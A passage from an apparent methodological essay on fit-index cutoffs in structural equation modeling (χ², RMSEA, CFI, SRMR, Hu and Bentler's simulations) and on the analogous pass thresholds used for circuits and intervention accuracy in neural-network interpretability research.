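|---|---|---|---|
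| 100 | 96 | 110 | Accept |
| 500 | 130 | 110 | Reject |
| 2,000 | 259 | 110 | Reject |

The model is equally wrong in every row. The test will reject almost any model for trivial errors if there are enough cases, and it can pass a bad model if there are few.

A software manual on ManualsOnline quotes Jöreskog, who wrote in 1969 that perfect fit may be an unrealistic hypothesis in most work with test data, and that a large enough sample would no doubt refute it. The manual also quotes Bentler and Bonett (1980), who objected that researchers were trying to prove a null hypothesis and could make χ² small "by simply reducing sample size". A small sample helps these researchers because they hope to keep the null hypothesis, whereas in most statistical tests researchers hope to reject it.

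The test also caused problems in model building. According to TIBCO's *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit*, researchers used to start with a few factors and add another each time the test rejected the model, until one passed. Steiger and Lind argued in 1980 that this procedure was flawed. If no simple model is exactly right, the number of factors a researcher chooses this way depends partly on how many people they tested.

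Small samples can also cause the opposite error. Zheng and Bentler found in simulations that with fewer than 200 cases, χ² tends to exceed its expected value, so the test may reject correct models too often. They recommend calculating the statistic differently for such samples and using a correction for data that are not normally distributed.

A minority of researchers still think a significant χ² should be decisive. Newsom (2023), in *Some Clarifications and Recommendations on Fit Indices*, describes their view as requiring researchers to correct or discard any model that fails the test. They have a point, because an error detected in a large sample may still be large. A 2017 editorial, *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit*, warns against blaming a failed test on sample size without checking where the model goes wrong. Most researchers, however, wanted to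 measure how large the misfit was. Kenny's less flattering explanation for the popularity of fit indices is that researchers still want to say a model fits well after the χ² test has rejected it.

### RMSEA, CFI and SRMR

Researchers have proposed hundreds of fit indices. Three of the most common are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), the comparative fit index (CFI) and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR).

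RMSEA estimates the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[ max(χ² − df, 0) / (df · (N − 1)) ]

Subtracting the degrees of freedom, df, removes the part of χ² that sampling error would produce on average. Dividing by N − 1 removes the direct effect of sample size. The result is an estimate of the error of approximation, which Browne and Cudeck (1992), in *Alternative Ways of Assessing Model Fit*, define as the misfit that would remain if we knew the whole population and chose the best possible estimates. Models with more free estimates usually fit better, so the formula also divides by df to penalize them. The square root undoes the squaring of residuals in the underlying misfit measure.

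For the three-factor model, RMSEA is √[43 / (87 × 499)], or about 0.031. The best possible value is zero, which the formula gives whenever χ² is below its degrees of freedom.

CFI, which Bentler introduced in *Comparative fit indexes in structural models* (1990), compares the model with a deliberately poor baseline. The baseline model normally lets each variable vary but assumes that no two variables correlate. The formula is

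CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ²₀ − df₀, 0)

where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to the baseline model. With 15 variables, the baseline fails to explain any of the 105 covariances, so it has 105 degrees of freedom. If its χ² is 1,500, its estimated misfit is 1,395, and the CFI of the three-factor model is 1 − 43/1,395, or about 0.969. The model has removed almost 97 percent of the baseline's misfit.

CFI therefore places a result between a baseline and a ceiling, much like the rescaled intervention accuracy in the previous section. A CFI of 0.95 is more comparable to a rescaled accuracy of 0.95 than to a raw accuracy of 0.95. CFI also depends on how poorly the baseline fits. Kenny points out that CFI tends to be lower when the variables are only weakly correlated, because a baseline that assumes no correlations is then less wrong. If the baseline's χ² were 600 instead of 1,500, the three-factor model's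 CFI would fall to about 0.91, although its own χ² and RMSEA would not change.

SRMR uses the residual correlations directly. For each pair of variables, we subtract the correlation that the model implies from the observed one, then square the differences, average them and take the square root:

SRMR = √[ 2 · Σ(r − r̂)² / (p(p + 1)) ]

Here r is an observed correlation and r̂ is the correlation the model implies. The sum covers every pair of variables, plus each variable paired with itself. These self-pairings add nothing if the model reproduces the variances. Zero again means perfect fit. We cannot calculate SRMR for the three-factor model from its χ², because SRMR requires the individual correlations.

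SRMR is easy to understand but, like intervention accuracy, it is an average. If the three-factor model missed ten correlations by 0.20 and reproduced the other 95 exactly, its SRMR would be only about 0.058. *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices* (Song and Hong, 2026) also makes the general point that fit indices summarize how much misfit there is, and researchers have to look at individual residual correlations to find out where it is. For instance, two survey questions with similar wording may correlate more strongly than the model predicts.

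### The first conventions

A fit index measures how large the misfit is, but researchers still have to decide how much is too much. The first popular cutoff for indices that run from 0 to 1 was 0.90. Researchers usually cited Bentler and Bonett's 1980 paper for this cutoff. That paper had proposed the normed fit index, an early relative of CFI.

*The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that Bentler and Bonett wrote that researchers would need experience to learn what different index values meant. In their own experience, models scoring below 0.90 "can usually be improved substantially", which doesn't imply that a model above 0.90 fits well. They were discussing only two indices, and CFI did not exist for another ten years.

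Lance and colleagues found that some early papers cited the remark accurately, but by 1987 others were citing it as a reason to reject models below 0.90 or to call models above it reasonable. Bentler himself wrote in 1992 that excellent models had normed fit index values above "0.90 or so". Lance and colleagues also searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 articles that cited the 1980 paper in connection with the 0.90 cutoff. Of these, 22 credited the paper with the idea that values above 0.90 indicate good fit, eight used the cutoff without explicitly crediting it to the paper, and only two described the original remark accurately.

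Browne and Cudeck set the conventions for RMSEA in a 1993 chapter, which a software manual on ManualsOnline quotes. They suggested that a value of about 0.05 or less indicates a close fit and about 0.08 or less a reasonable one, and said they would not want to use a model with a value above 0.1. They wrote that the 0.05 figure was "based on subjective judgment" and could not be regarded as infallible, but they considered it more reasonable than requiring an RMSEA of zero.

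These bands describe the population value, which researchers can only estimate. Kenny notes that a model with a population RMSEA of 0.05 might have a sample RMSEA above 0.10, particularly if it has few degrees of freedom. In one example, a model with one degree of freedom and 70 cases has an RMSEA of 0.126, even though its χ² of 2.098 is not statistically significant.

### Hu and Bentler's simulations

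By the late 1990s, researchers had many fit indices, with cutoffs based mostly on experience. Hu and Bentler (1999) tested the cutoffs by simulation. In a simulation, researchers generate the data from a model they chose, so they know which models are correct and can count how often a cutoff leads them to reject a correct model or accept an incorrect one.

Hu and Bentler used two population models, each with 15 observed variables and three correlated factors. *The Search for "Optimal" Cutoff Properties* (Sivo, Fan and colleagues, 2006), which repeated part of the study, gives the details. In the simple model, each variable had a loading of 0.70 to 0.80 on one factor, and the correlations between the factors were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. In the complex model, a few variables also had a loading of 0.70 on a second factor.

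Hu and Bentler then fitted correct models and models with deliberate errors to the simulated data. For the simple population, the wrong models set one or two of the correlations between factors to zero. For the complex population, they left out one or two of the extra loadings. The samples had 150, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 cases, and the study used seven kinds of data, including normal data and several departures from normality.

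One of these errors, setting the factor correlation of 0.50 to zero, implies that the five variables on one factor are uncorrelated with the five on the other. In the population, those 25 correlations range from about 0.25 to 0.32. By a rough calculation, this error alone would produce an SRMR of about 0.13 if the other estimates kept their true values. The SRMR of a correct model would differ from zero only through sampling error. A cutoff of 0.08 lies between the two, so it can distinguish a model with this particular error from a correct one.

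To choose their cutoffs, Hu and Bentler tried a range of values for individual indices and for pairs. They counted how often each cutoff or pair of cutoffs rejected a correct model and how often it accepted a misspecified one, then looked for cutoffs that kept the sum of the two error rates low. Adding the rates treats both errors as equally serious, so a researcher who cares more about one of them would choose a different cutoff. Sivo and colleagues, for example, looked for the strictest cutoffs that would never reject a correct model in their simulations. For CFI, these rose from about 0.95 with 150 cases to 0.99 with 1,000.

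Hu and Bentler concluded that a relatively good fit requires a CFI close to 0.95, an RMSEA close to 0.06 and an SRMR close to 0.08. They recommended using SRMR with a second index, such as CFI or RMSEA, because SRMR responded most strongly to wrong correlations between factors, while CFI and RMSEA responded most strongly to missing loadings. A model that passes on only one index may therefore contain errors that index tends to miss.

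By these standards, the three-factor model passes on RMSEA and CFI, even though the χ² test of exact fit rejects it. Whether it meets the paired criterion depends on its SRMR. The χ² test also rejects the one-factor model of the Rosenberg items (χ² = 17.97 on 5 degrees of freedom). That model's CFI of 0.981 and SRMR of 0.021 are well within Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, but its RMSEA of 0.074 is too high. Under Browne and Cudeck's older convention, the same RMSEA would count as reasonable.

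### How the recommendations became pass marks

Hu and Bentler worded their cutoffs cautiously. They wrote "close to" before each value, and said it was difficult to name a specific cutoff for an index because none worked equally well across sample sizes, estimation methods and kinds of data. They also found that RMSEA rejected too many correct models in small samples, so they considered it less suitable there. The 2017 editorial adds that Hu and Bentler warned against overgeneralizing beyond the models they had simulated. The Rosenberg model, for instance, has only one factor, so it cannot contain either of the errors they put in those models.

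Researchers widely adopted the cutoffs despite these warnings. The editorial cites a 2009 review by Jackson and colleagues, in which almost 60 percent of studies explicitly used Hu and Bentler's cutoffs. The review found no evidence that researchers were heeding the warnings about applying them strictly. Hu and Bentler's article had more than 42,000 citations on Google Scholar by August 2017. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) reports more than 95,000 citations by 2023 and describes reliance on fixed cutoffs as nearly universal. Citation counts don't show how each paper used the article, and some of those papers criticize it, but together with the 2009 review they suggest that the cutoffs had become standard practice.

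Researchers have not always followed the recommendation to use the cutoffs in pairs. Howard, Boudreaux and colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 factor analyses from leading organizational science journals in *A literature review of model fit and model comparisons*. They identify inadvisable combinations of indices as one of three important informal practices in the field.

The cutoffs also had advantages. A shared standard made it harder for researchers to report only the indices that made a model look good. Newsom credits Hu and Bentler with raising the standard for good fit and bringing researchers closer to agreement on which indices to report. In Newsom's experience, models tend to reach the recommended values when no sensible change would improve them much, which may help explain why the cutoffs have lasted. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one person's experience, as did the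 original remark about 0.90.

The values remain the usual point of comparison even for researchers developing alternatives. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (2026) plots its own cutoffs beside 0.95, 0.06 and 0.08. Newsom advises against treating such values as "written in stone", but observes that people perceive a CFI of 0.94 as meaningfully different from one of 0.95.

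## Why the fixed cutoffs misled researchers

Hu and Bentler built the models in their simulations, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each one. Researchers with real data have to infer how wrong a model is from the fit indices alone. Later studies found that the cutoffs are a poor guide to this. Of two models with the same error, one can pass and the other fail because of differences in sample size or measurement quality.

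### A question of degree treated as yes or no

Researchers turned to fit indices to measure the size of a model's misfit. But Hu and Bentler chose their cutoffs by how well the cutoffs separated exactly correct models from models with an error. *In search of golden rules* (Marsh, Hau and Wen, 2004) objected that this reasoning suits a test of statistical significance better than a judgment of degree. Many of the misspecified models in the simulations had acceptable fit, even by the new, stricter cutoffs. The simulations counted rejecting such a model as a success, although it is a mistake to reject a model whose misfit is acceptable.

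Averages from Sivo and colleagues show how well a wrong model could fit. One wrong model set the correlation of 0.50 between two factors to zero, yet its average CFI of 0.969 and average RMSEA of 0.048 both met the cutoffs. Another also set the correlation of 0.40 to zero and still passed, with averages of 0.959 and 0.056. Only SRMR, which averaged 0.19 and 0.23, indicated that these two models fit poorly. That supports Hu and Bentler's advice to pair SRMR with another index, but a researcher who looked only at CFI and RMSEA would have accepted both models.

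Larger samples made this worse. Marsh, Hau and Wen point out that the chance of rejecting a misspecified model fell substantially as the sample grew, although more data should make an error easier to detect. Suppose the first of these wrong models has an RMSEA of 0.048 in the whole population. The cutoff would reject it only when chance pushed the estimate above 0.06. Roughly calculated, that would happen in about 16 percent of samples of 150, about 1 percent of samples of 500, and almost no samples of 1,000, because estimates from larger samples tend to be closer to 0.048.

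According to Marsh, Hau and Wen, the indices were all more useful for comparing nested models, where one model is a restricted version of the other, than for judging a single model against a cutoff.

*The Devil is Mainly in the Nuisance Parameters* (Heene, Maraun and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fit index with a fixed cutoff is another yes-or-no hypothesis test, like the χ² test researchers wanted to get away from. The χ² test is known to reject about 5 percent of correct models when its assumptions hold, but the error rate of a CFI cutoff of 0.95 varies between models, and researchers rarely know what it is for theirs.

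### The best cutoff depends on the true model

Hu and Bentler used one correct model of each type. Sivo and colleagues let six related models take turns at being the true one, and fitted simpler, wrong models to the data each produced. In three of these comparisons, the wrong model left out exactly one extra loading of 0.70. These were the average results:

| True model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
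| Three extra loadings, one left out | 0.950 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Two extra loadings, one left out | 0.952 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| One extra loading, left out | 0.930 | 0.077 | 0.096 |

A researcher would describe the three errors in the same words, although the missing loading belongs to a different variable each time. Under Hu and Bentler's paired rule for CFI and SRMR, the model in the second row passes and the one in the third row fails. The model in the first row is right at the CFI cutoff and fails on SRMR.

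Sivo and colleagues also looked for the most lenient cutoff that would reject every wrong model. With 1,000 cases, the CFI cutoff had to be 0.99 for data from one true model but only 0.95 for data from another. The SRMR cutoff ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, so a fixed cutoff of 0.08 would be stricter than necessary for some of these models and too lenient for others.

Sample size matters just as much. With 150 cases, correct models had an average SRMR of 0.070, close to the cutoff, and some reached 0.12. With 5,000 cases, the average was 0.012. For CFI with 150 cases, no single cutoff could keep every correct model and reject every wrong one, because the first required a cutoff no higher than 0.95 and the second sometimes required 1.00.

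These figures make the cutoffs look somewhat worse than they are, because Sivo and colleagues allowed no errors, so the most extreme sample decided each result. Their findings on correct models are also reassuring, since most indices gave nearly the same average for every such model and the distribution of the data hardly mattered. The cutoffs are unreliable mainly for wrong models, which researchers need them to catch.

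### How better measurement can make the same error look worse

Heene and colleagues use the term "nuisance parameters" for features that affect the result without being part of the error. The most troubling is probably the size of the loadings. The editorial *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* cites simulation studies by Heene, Hilbert and colleagues (2011) and by McNeish, An and Hancock (published online in 2017), which found that the cutoffs and the χ² test are less likely to reject a wrong model when loadings are low, near 0.40. Poor measurement therefore makes models seem to fit well.

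For example, suppose a questionnaire measures two traits with five items each, the correlation between the traits is 0.50, and a researcher proposes a model in which they are unrelated. That assumption is equally wrong whether the items are good or bad, but the resulting misfit depends on their loadings. If every item has a loading of 0.8, the true correlation between an item for one trait and an item for the other is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model implies a correlation of zero, so it is off by 0.32 for all 25 such pairs. If every loading is 0.4, the true correlation is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the model is off by only 0.08.

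From these numbers we can calculate the fit indices for the whole population, without any sampling error:

| Index | Hu and Bentler's cutoff | Loadings of 0.8 | Loadings of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.216 (fail) | 0.054 (pass) |
| RMSEA | 0.06 or lower | 0.080 (fail) | 0.042 (pass) |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.961 (pass) | 0.869 (fail) |

SRMR and RMSEA show better fit for the worse questionnaire. Its items measure the traits so poorly that the correlation between the traits barely shows up in the answers, so even a wrong model fits them closely. CFI ranks the questionnaires the other way because it compares the model's misfit with a baseline's, and the baseline also has little misfit when all the correlations are weak. If a researcher improved the questionnaire, SRMR and RMSEA would get worse and CFI would get better, even though the theory would be just as wrong as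 before.

The editorial includes a similar simulation, in which the true model had two factors with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.60 and the wrong model treated them as one. In 1,000 simulated samples of 200 people, with loadings typical of a real personality questionnaire, the cutoffs, especially those for RMSEA and SRMR, rejected the wrong model too rarely. Even at the higher correlation, the two factors share only 36 percent of their variance, so a researcher who accepted the one-factor model would be seriously mistaken.

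The number of items also matters. If we give each trait in the example ten items instead of five, with loadings of 0.8, RMSEA falls from 0.080 to 0.039 and the model passes. SRMR hardly changes, at 0.221. RMSEA falls because it divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, which rise from 35 to 170, while the misfit barely grows. According to the editorial, adding items tends to lower RMSEA whatever the type of error. Adding items usually makes CFI slightly worse, but in this example CFI improves to 0.983.

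The method of calculation can also affect whether a model meets a cutoff. Holgado-Tello, Sánchez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Cut-off Points for RMSEA and SRMR in Structural Equation Modeling*, compared two ways of estimating the same models and found that RMSEA, SRMR and the error rates all depended on the method. Yuan (2005), in *Fit Indices Versus Test Statistics*, found that the relationship between an index's values under different conditions changed substantially with the sample size, the distribution of the data and the test statistic used to calculate the index. Yuan also warns that an index may seem stable for artificial reasons. Sivo and colleagues suspect this of CFI, which cannot rise above 1 and so has little room to vary when a model fits well.

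Intervention accuracy also depends on factors other than how well the algorithm describes the network. An algorithm that rarely predicts a change in the network's output has few chances to be wrong, just like a model of a poor questionnaire. The conjunction network's score could be about 71 or 90 percent depending only on the mix of swaps, so the algorithm would fail a fixed cutoff of 85 percent in one study and pass it in another.

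### The same misfit against a weaker baseline

A weaker baseline can also turn a passing CFI into a failing one. The χ² of the three-factor model from the previous section exceeds its degrees of freedom by 43. Its CFI is 1 − 43/1,395 = 0.969 with the original baseline, which passes the 0.95 cutoff, but 1 − 43/495 = 0.913 with the weaker one, which fails. The cutoff allows an excess of about 70 with the original baseline and about 25 with the weaker one.

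Kenny gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a five-item scale has a Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), a close relative of CFI, of 0.95. The researcher then adds seven variables, uncorrelated with one another, that describe each person's experimental condition. The baseline model, which assumes no correlations, is now correct for many more pairs of variables, so the TLI might fall below 0.90.

Kenny therefore recommends checking the baseline before relying on CFI or TLI. If the baseline's own RMSEA is below 0.158, these indices may not be informative. The figure comes from a simple relationship:

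TLI = 1 − (RMSEA of the model / RMSEA of the baseline)²

A model with an RMSEA of 0.05 has a TLI of 0.90 if the baseline model's RMSEA is 0.158, and a lower TLI if the baseline's RMSEA is smaller. For the three-factor model with 500 observations, the baseline's RMSEA is 0.163 in the first case, just above Kenny's minimum of 0.158, and 0.097 in the second, which is below it. Under Kenny's rule, the researcher should not use the second case's CFI of 0.913 to reject the model.

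### Picking the index that passes

The indices are sensitive to different things, so they often disagree, and a researcher can usually find one that gives the desired answer. Kenny calls this cherry-picking and argues that anyone who leaves out a popular index should give a good reason.

Reasons to discount a fit index are easy to find, however. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports a CFI of 0.91 and an SRMR of 0.07 for a questionnaire about people's dependence on AI chatbots. It gives less weight to RMSEA because RMSEA can reject too many correct models when there are few degrees of freedom. RMSEA does have this weakness, and the argument may be right here. But a CFI of 0.91 meets only the older cutoff of 0.90, and the same literature contains reasons to distrust CFI and SRMR. Researchers who look for an index's faults only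 after it gives an unwelcome result will end up with a biased selection of indices.

Other recent studies could also have claimed a good fit by reporting only the favorable index, but they didn't. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) analyzed answers that five language models gave to a questionnaire about learning habits. For Gemini, the expected five-factor model met the study's criterion for SRMR (0.06) but not for CFI (0.81) or RMSEA (0.14). Two other language models also met only the SRMR criterion. The study concluded that the five-factor model fitted none of the language models well, but a paper that reported only SRMR could have claimed success for three of them.

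Preregistering cutoffs, or recording them before the analysis, makes selective reporting harder. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) preregistered its criteria. Its main model passed on RMSEA, at 0.079 against a limit of 0.08, but failed on CFI, at 0.528 when it needed to be above 0.90. The researchers then tried a more flexible model, which also failed on CFI. They reported both results and based their conclusions on other evidence.

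Even so, it is hard to tell from these figures how badly the main model fit. Its TLI was 0.518, which by the formula above implies a baseline RMSEA of about 0.114, well under Kenny's minimum. The answers were probably so weakly correlated that CFI was bound to look poor and RMSEA good. Preregistration kept the researchers from choosing between the two indices afterward, but it gave them no way to decide which one to trust.

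Researchers can also change the model until it passes. SEM software can list which additional loadings or correlations would reduce χ² the most, and a researcher can add them one at a time. Some of these additions correct real errors, but others only fit noise. Even if all 30 loadings that the three-factor model leaves out are really zero, one or two will look statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a typical sample. Hu and Bentler's simulations tested models that nobody had adjusted to fit the sample, so their error rates don't apply to a model that was revised until it reached 0.95. Testing the final model on new data is a much better check. Researchers who adjust an alignment or an algorithm until its intervention accuracy looks high enough face the same problem.

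### Models of nothing that pass

A model can pass on every index at the first attempt and still describe nothing real. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* asked people survey questions about a word with no meaning. In one of the studies, a factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, but it reproduced the correlations without identifying what caused them. Closer analysis showed that the answers came from three groups of people with different answering habits, such as choosing the midpoint or answering at random, and not from a common factor. In other cases, people may have invented a meaning for the word and answered consistently with it.

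Pokropek's *From keyword-based text measures to latent variables* (2026) applies factor models to words. The method treats keywords like the items of a questionnaire, but instead of correlations between people's answers, it uses the similarity of the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A researcher might use it to check whether a set of words about war and fear all reflect a single theme, such as anxiety about war. Pokropek also ran a simulation with randomly chosen keywords to see how the fit indices behave when a model has no theory behind it.

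Yanitski and Westbury (2026) explain in *semanticfa* why the choice of random comparison matters. Their software compares real questionnaire items with random embeddings, which are almost unrelated to one another, so outperforming them is a weak test. Pokropek's random words keep the general similarity that real items share, so they are probably a fairer comparison.

A small model of random words can pass because the data can contradict it in only a few ways. A one-factor model has only two degrees of freedom with four keywords, compared with 20 with eight. Weak similarities can also help a model pass on SRMR, because it can't miss a correlation by much if the correlation is close to zero. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues study the broader tendency of some models to fit many different data patterns well, whether or not the models are true.

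Pokropek's simulation uses word embeddings, so its results may not carry over to human answers. But unlike Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, it provides a baseline for how well a meaningless model fits. If models of random words often pass a cutoff, passing it is weak evidence for a theory. The alignments trained on an untrained language model, which reached intervention accuracies of up to 69 percent, provide the same kind of baseline for interpretability.

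A good overall fit can also hide a failure in the part of a model that matters most. An SEM usually has a measurement part, which specifies which items reflect which latent variable, and a structural part, which specifies how the latent variables affect one another. The theory is mostly in the structural part, but most of the degrees of freedom come from the measurement part. Heene and colleagues simulated a model with six latent variables and eight causal paths between them. With five items per latent variable, such a model would have about 394 degrees of freedom, only four of which would test the paths.

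Heene and colleagues cite a 2002 review of 14 studies by McDonald and Ho, which found that the measurement parts of the models fitted better than the structural parts and masked the structural parts' errors. Other researchers have since developed versions of the fit indices for the structural part alone. These did somewhat better than the ordinary indices in Heene and colleagues' simulations, but none of them, with a fixed cutoff, was entirely satisfactory at both accepting correct structures and rejecting wrong ones.

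### Exact fit, approximate fit and rules of thumb

SEM researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some would go back to the χ² test alone. Kenny cites a 2007 paper by Barrett as an example of the view that fit indices add nothing to the analysis and mostly let researchers claim that a misspecified model isn't so bad. Hayduk and colleagues argued the same year that cutoffs for fit indices can mislead and invite misuse.

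The best argument for this position is that a small misfit doesn't imply a small error. A model includes specific claims, for example that one variable has no effect on another. If the χ² test rejects the model, at least one of its claims or assumptions is probably false, and the researcher ought to find out which. Hayduk has pointed out that a mistake with serious consequences for a theory, such as leaving out a causal path, may change the predicted correlations only slightly. The model would then score as a close fit even though its main claim is wrong. The χ² test is also generally better than the usual cutoffs at detecting errors, according to *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit*.

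But Hayduk's point also counts against the χ² test. The test may also miss an error that barely changes the correlations, and no test of fit can distinguish between models that predict exactly the same correlations. The test also depends on measurement quality. In the two-trait example, with a sample of 200 people, it would reject the wrong model about 98 percent of the time with loadings of 0.8, but only about 38 percent of the time with loadings of 0.4. Supporters of exact fit therefore have to concede that a model may pass only because the study was too small or its measurements too poor.

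Defenders of approximate fit, such as Browne and Cudeck, assume that every model is wrong somewhere. On that assumption, a test of exact fit mostly measures whether the sample was large enough to detect the error, so they would rather estimate the size of the misfit. This argument is strong when a model is meant to summarize or predict, because a model with a small misfit reproduces the observed correlations closely even if parts of it are false. Sivo and colleagues, whose simulations assumed that some models were exactly correct, acknowledge that most SEM researchers see models as useful approximations. They suggest that future simulations use models that are all wrong to different degrees.

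The weakness of this position is that fit indices measure misfit in the correlations, while researchers usually care about errors in the theory. The example with two traits shows how loosely misfit and theoretical error are related. Defenders of approximate fit also have to concede that an estimate of misfit doesn't determine how much is acceptable, so someone eventually has to choose a cutoff. Interpretability researchers who use intervention accuracy face much the same problems.

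Kenny says that most analysts consider fit indices valuable but warn against relying strictly on cutoffs. Newsom and others who keep the cutoffs as rough aids can point out that no alternative is as convenient. Without shared values, researchers could describe almost any result as good. There is also evidence that the cutoffs work reasonably well as a warning. In simulations by Sivo and colleagues, correct models had an average CFI of at least 0.993 and an average RMSEA of at most 0.017 at every sample size. A CFI of 0.85 for a similar model with similar data is therefore a good reason to suspect a problem.

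A CFI of 0.96 is much weaker evidence that a similar model is right, since wrong models in the same simulations often scored that high. People who use the cutoffs as rough aids have to accept this, and that the values may not apply to models unlike those in the simulations. Palíšek, Chvojka and Literová go further in *Abandon All Thumbs Ye Who Model* and argue that universal cutoffs are impossible. Masaryk University's *How to interpret factor analysis*, which summarizes their work, recommends reading the indices together with the sample size, model complexity, item quality and research purpose. That is sensible advice, but two careful researchers could follow it and still disagree about the same model. Some methodologists have therefore tried to calculate a definite cutoff for each study.

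## Cutoffs already used in interpretability, and the case for fixing one

Interpretability researchers set cutoffs anywhere from 80 to 99 percent, often on different scores. The field has no article like Hu and Bentler's that supplies one set of cutoffs for most studies to cite. A cutoff can be very useful, particularly if the researcher sets it before the test, but most of the arguments for having one don't require every study to use the same value.

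### Bars in recent papers

Researchers use many of these cutoffs to decide what counts as a circuit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, look for the smallest set of components that carries a variable. They count a set as sufficient if swapping it gives an intervention accuracy above a cutoff. Their main cutoffs are 0.90 and 0.95, and they don't explain either value in the main text or methods.

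Other researchers replace everything outside a circuit and measure how much of the full network's performance the circuit recovers. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, uses the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80 percent. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, describes a search that adds connections until the circuit recovers between 99 and 101 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. Because this band applies to an average, a circuit that recovered 50 percent on half the prompts and 150 percent on the rest would pass.

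Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, requires at least 85 percent because anything less does not reproduce the behavior well enough to be a circuit, which is closer to a definition than a reason. Elimadi has a better argument for a second cutoff, the task accuracy that models needed before their circuits were compared. It was 85 or 90 percent, depending on how the model was trained, while a model that had never learned the task scored 55.4 percent. All the models compared scored above 99 percent, so the exact cutoff made no difference.

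Some cutoffs are set relative to a control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all its random sets, so the test was probably too easy to distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether an intervention has a larger effect than a matched control that carries no information about the variable. In one case, an intervention's effect was reliably larger than that of a random direction, but a direction trained on scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it.

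The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) acknowledges that success thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need to be calibrated against evidence.

### What happened to McCann's four bars

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes a detailed argument for fixed bars and reports what happened when a network faced them. McCann trained a small transformer, with about 104,000 weights, to read sequences of brackets. At each position, the network reports the type of bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence is valid so far. McCann then wrote a description of how the network works and tested it against four bars:

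| Bar | What it compares | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | The network's output probabilities and the algorithm's answers | KL divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 (miss) |
| Parametric | The weights of the network and of the description | Mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 (passes by construction) |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of fixing one component at its average | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 (passes by construction) |
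| Predictive | Predicted and measured losses after disabling one component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 (passes by construction) |

McCann gives reasons for the first two thresholds. A KL divergence below 0.0001 is within the noise of the network's own probabilities, and the parametric threshold allows an error of about 1% of a typical weight. For the two correlations, McCann explains what passing would mean but not why the threshold should be 0.99 rather than, say, 0.95.

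McCann says plainly that three of the passes are empty and treats them as checks that the software works. The description is the trained network itself, slightly rearranged and with its parts labeled, so its weights match automatically. The two correlations compare the measured effect with a prediction that is mathematically equal to it, apart from small numerical errors.

The network missed the remaining cutoff, scoring 1.74 times the maximum allowed. McCann reports this as a near miss and does not change the claim. The score is the average for three outputs: 0.000363 for the count of open brackets, 0.000122 for validity and 0.0000375 for bracket type. A claim about bracket type alone would have passed, so McCann could easily have narrowed the claim after seeing the result.

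But the behavioral bar only concerns the network's answers on ordinary inputs. None of the four bars seriously tested whether the description of this network's mechanism was right. The causal and predictive bars might have done so with McCann's original prediction method, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann openly reports replacing that method and had a good technical reason, since it is unreliable once training has nearly finished. Still, the pass mark stayed at 0.99 while a test that was very hard to pass became impossible to fail. Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't help much unless the researcher also fixes the method of measurement.

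The bars were more useful when McCann applied the same description to four more networks with the same input and output weights but different random starting weights inside. Three of the four passed the behavioral bar, but all four failed the others, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69, so their parts did not correspond even when their behavior matched. This led McCann to the paper's main finding that such networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann credits the bars with making "failures sharp instead of negotiable". That seems fair, although even the highest correlation, 0.69, would have failed a bar of 0.80, so the finding did not depend on the exact value.

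McCann also damaged a copy of the first network so that it confused neighboring counts of open brackets. The copy's behavioral score was nearly a thousand times worse than the original's. But both networks fail the behavioral bar, so a reader who saw only "fail" could not tell a near miss from a badly broken network.

### What a bar fixed in advance can do

The best reason to record an accuracy cutoff beforehand is that a failed claim then, in McCann's words, "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". Without a recorded cutoff, a researcher who hoped for 95 percent and got 83 can write that the network "largely" implements the algorithm, and readers won't know that the result fell short of what the researcher hoped for.

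In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied where language models select a plus or a minus sign in a worked mathematical solution. They used 1,000 solutions to choose which layers to test and to set the cutoffs for passing, then recorded these choices before looking at 2,253 new solutions. The models passed 23 of the 29 checks, and Agarwal and colleagues report all six misses, so readers can judge the successes against the total number of attempts.

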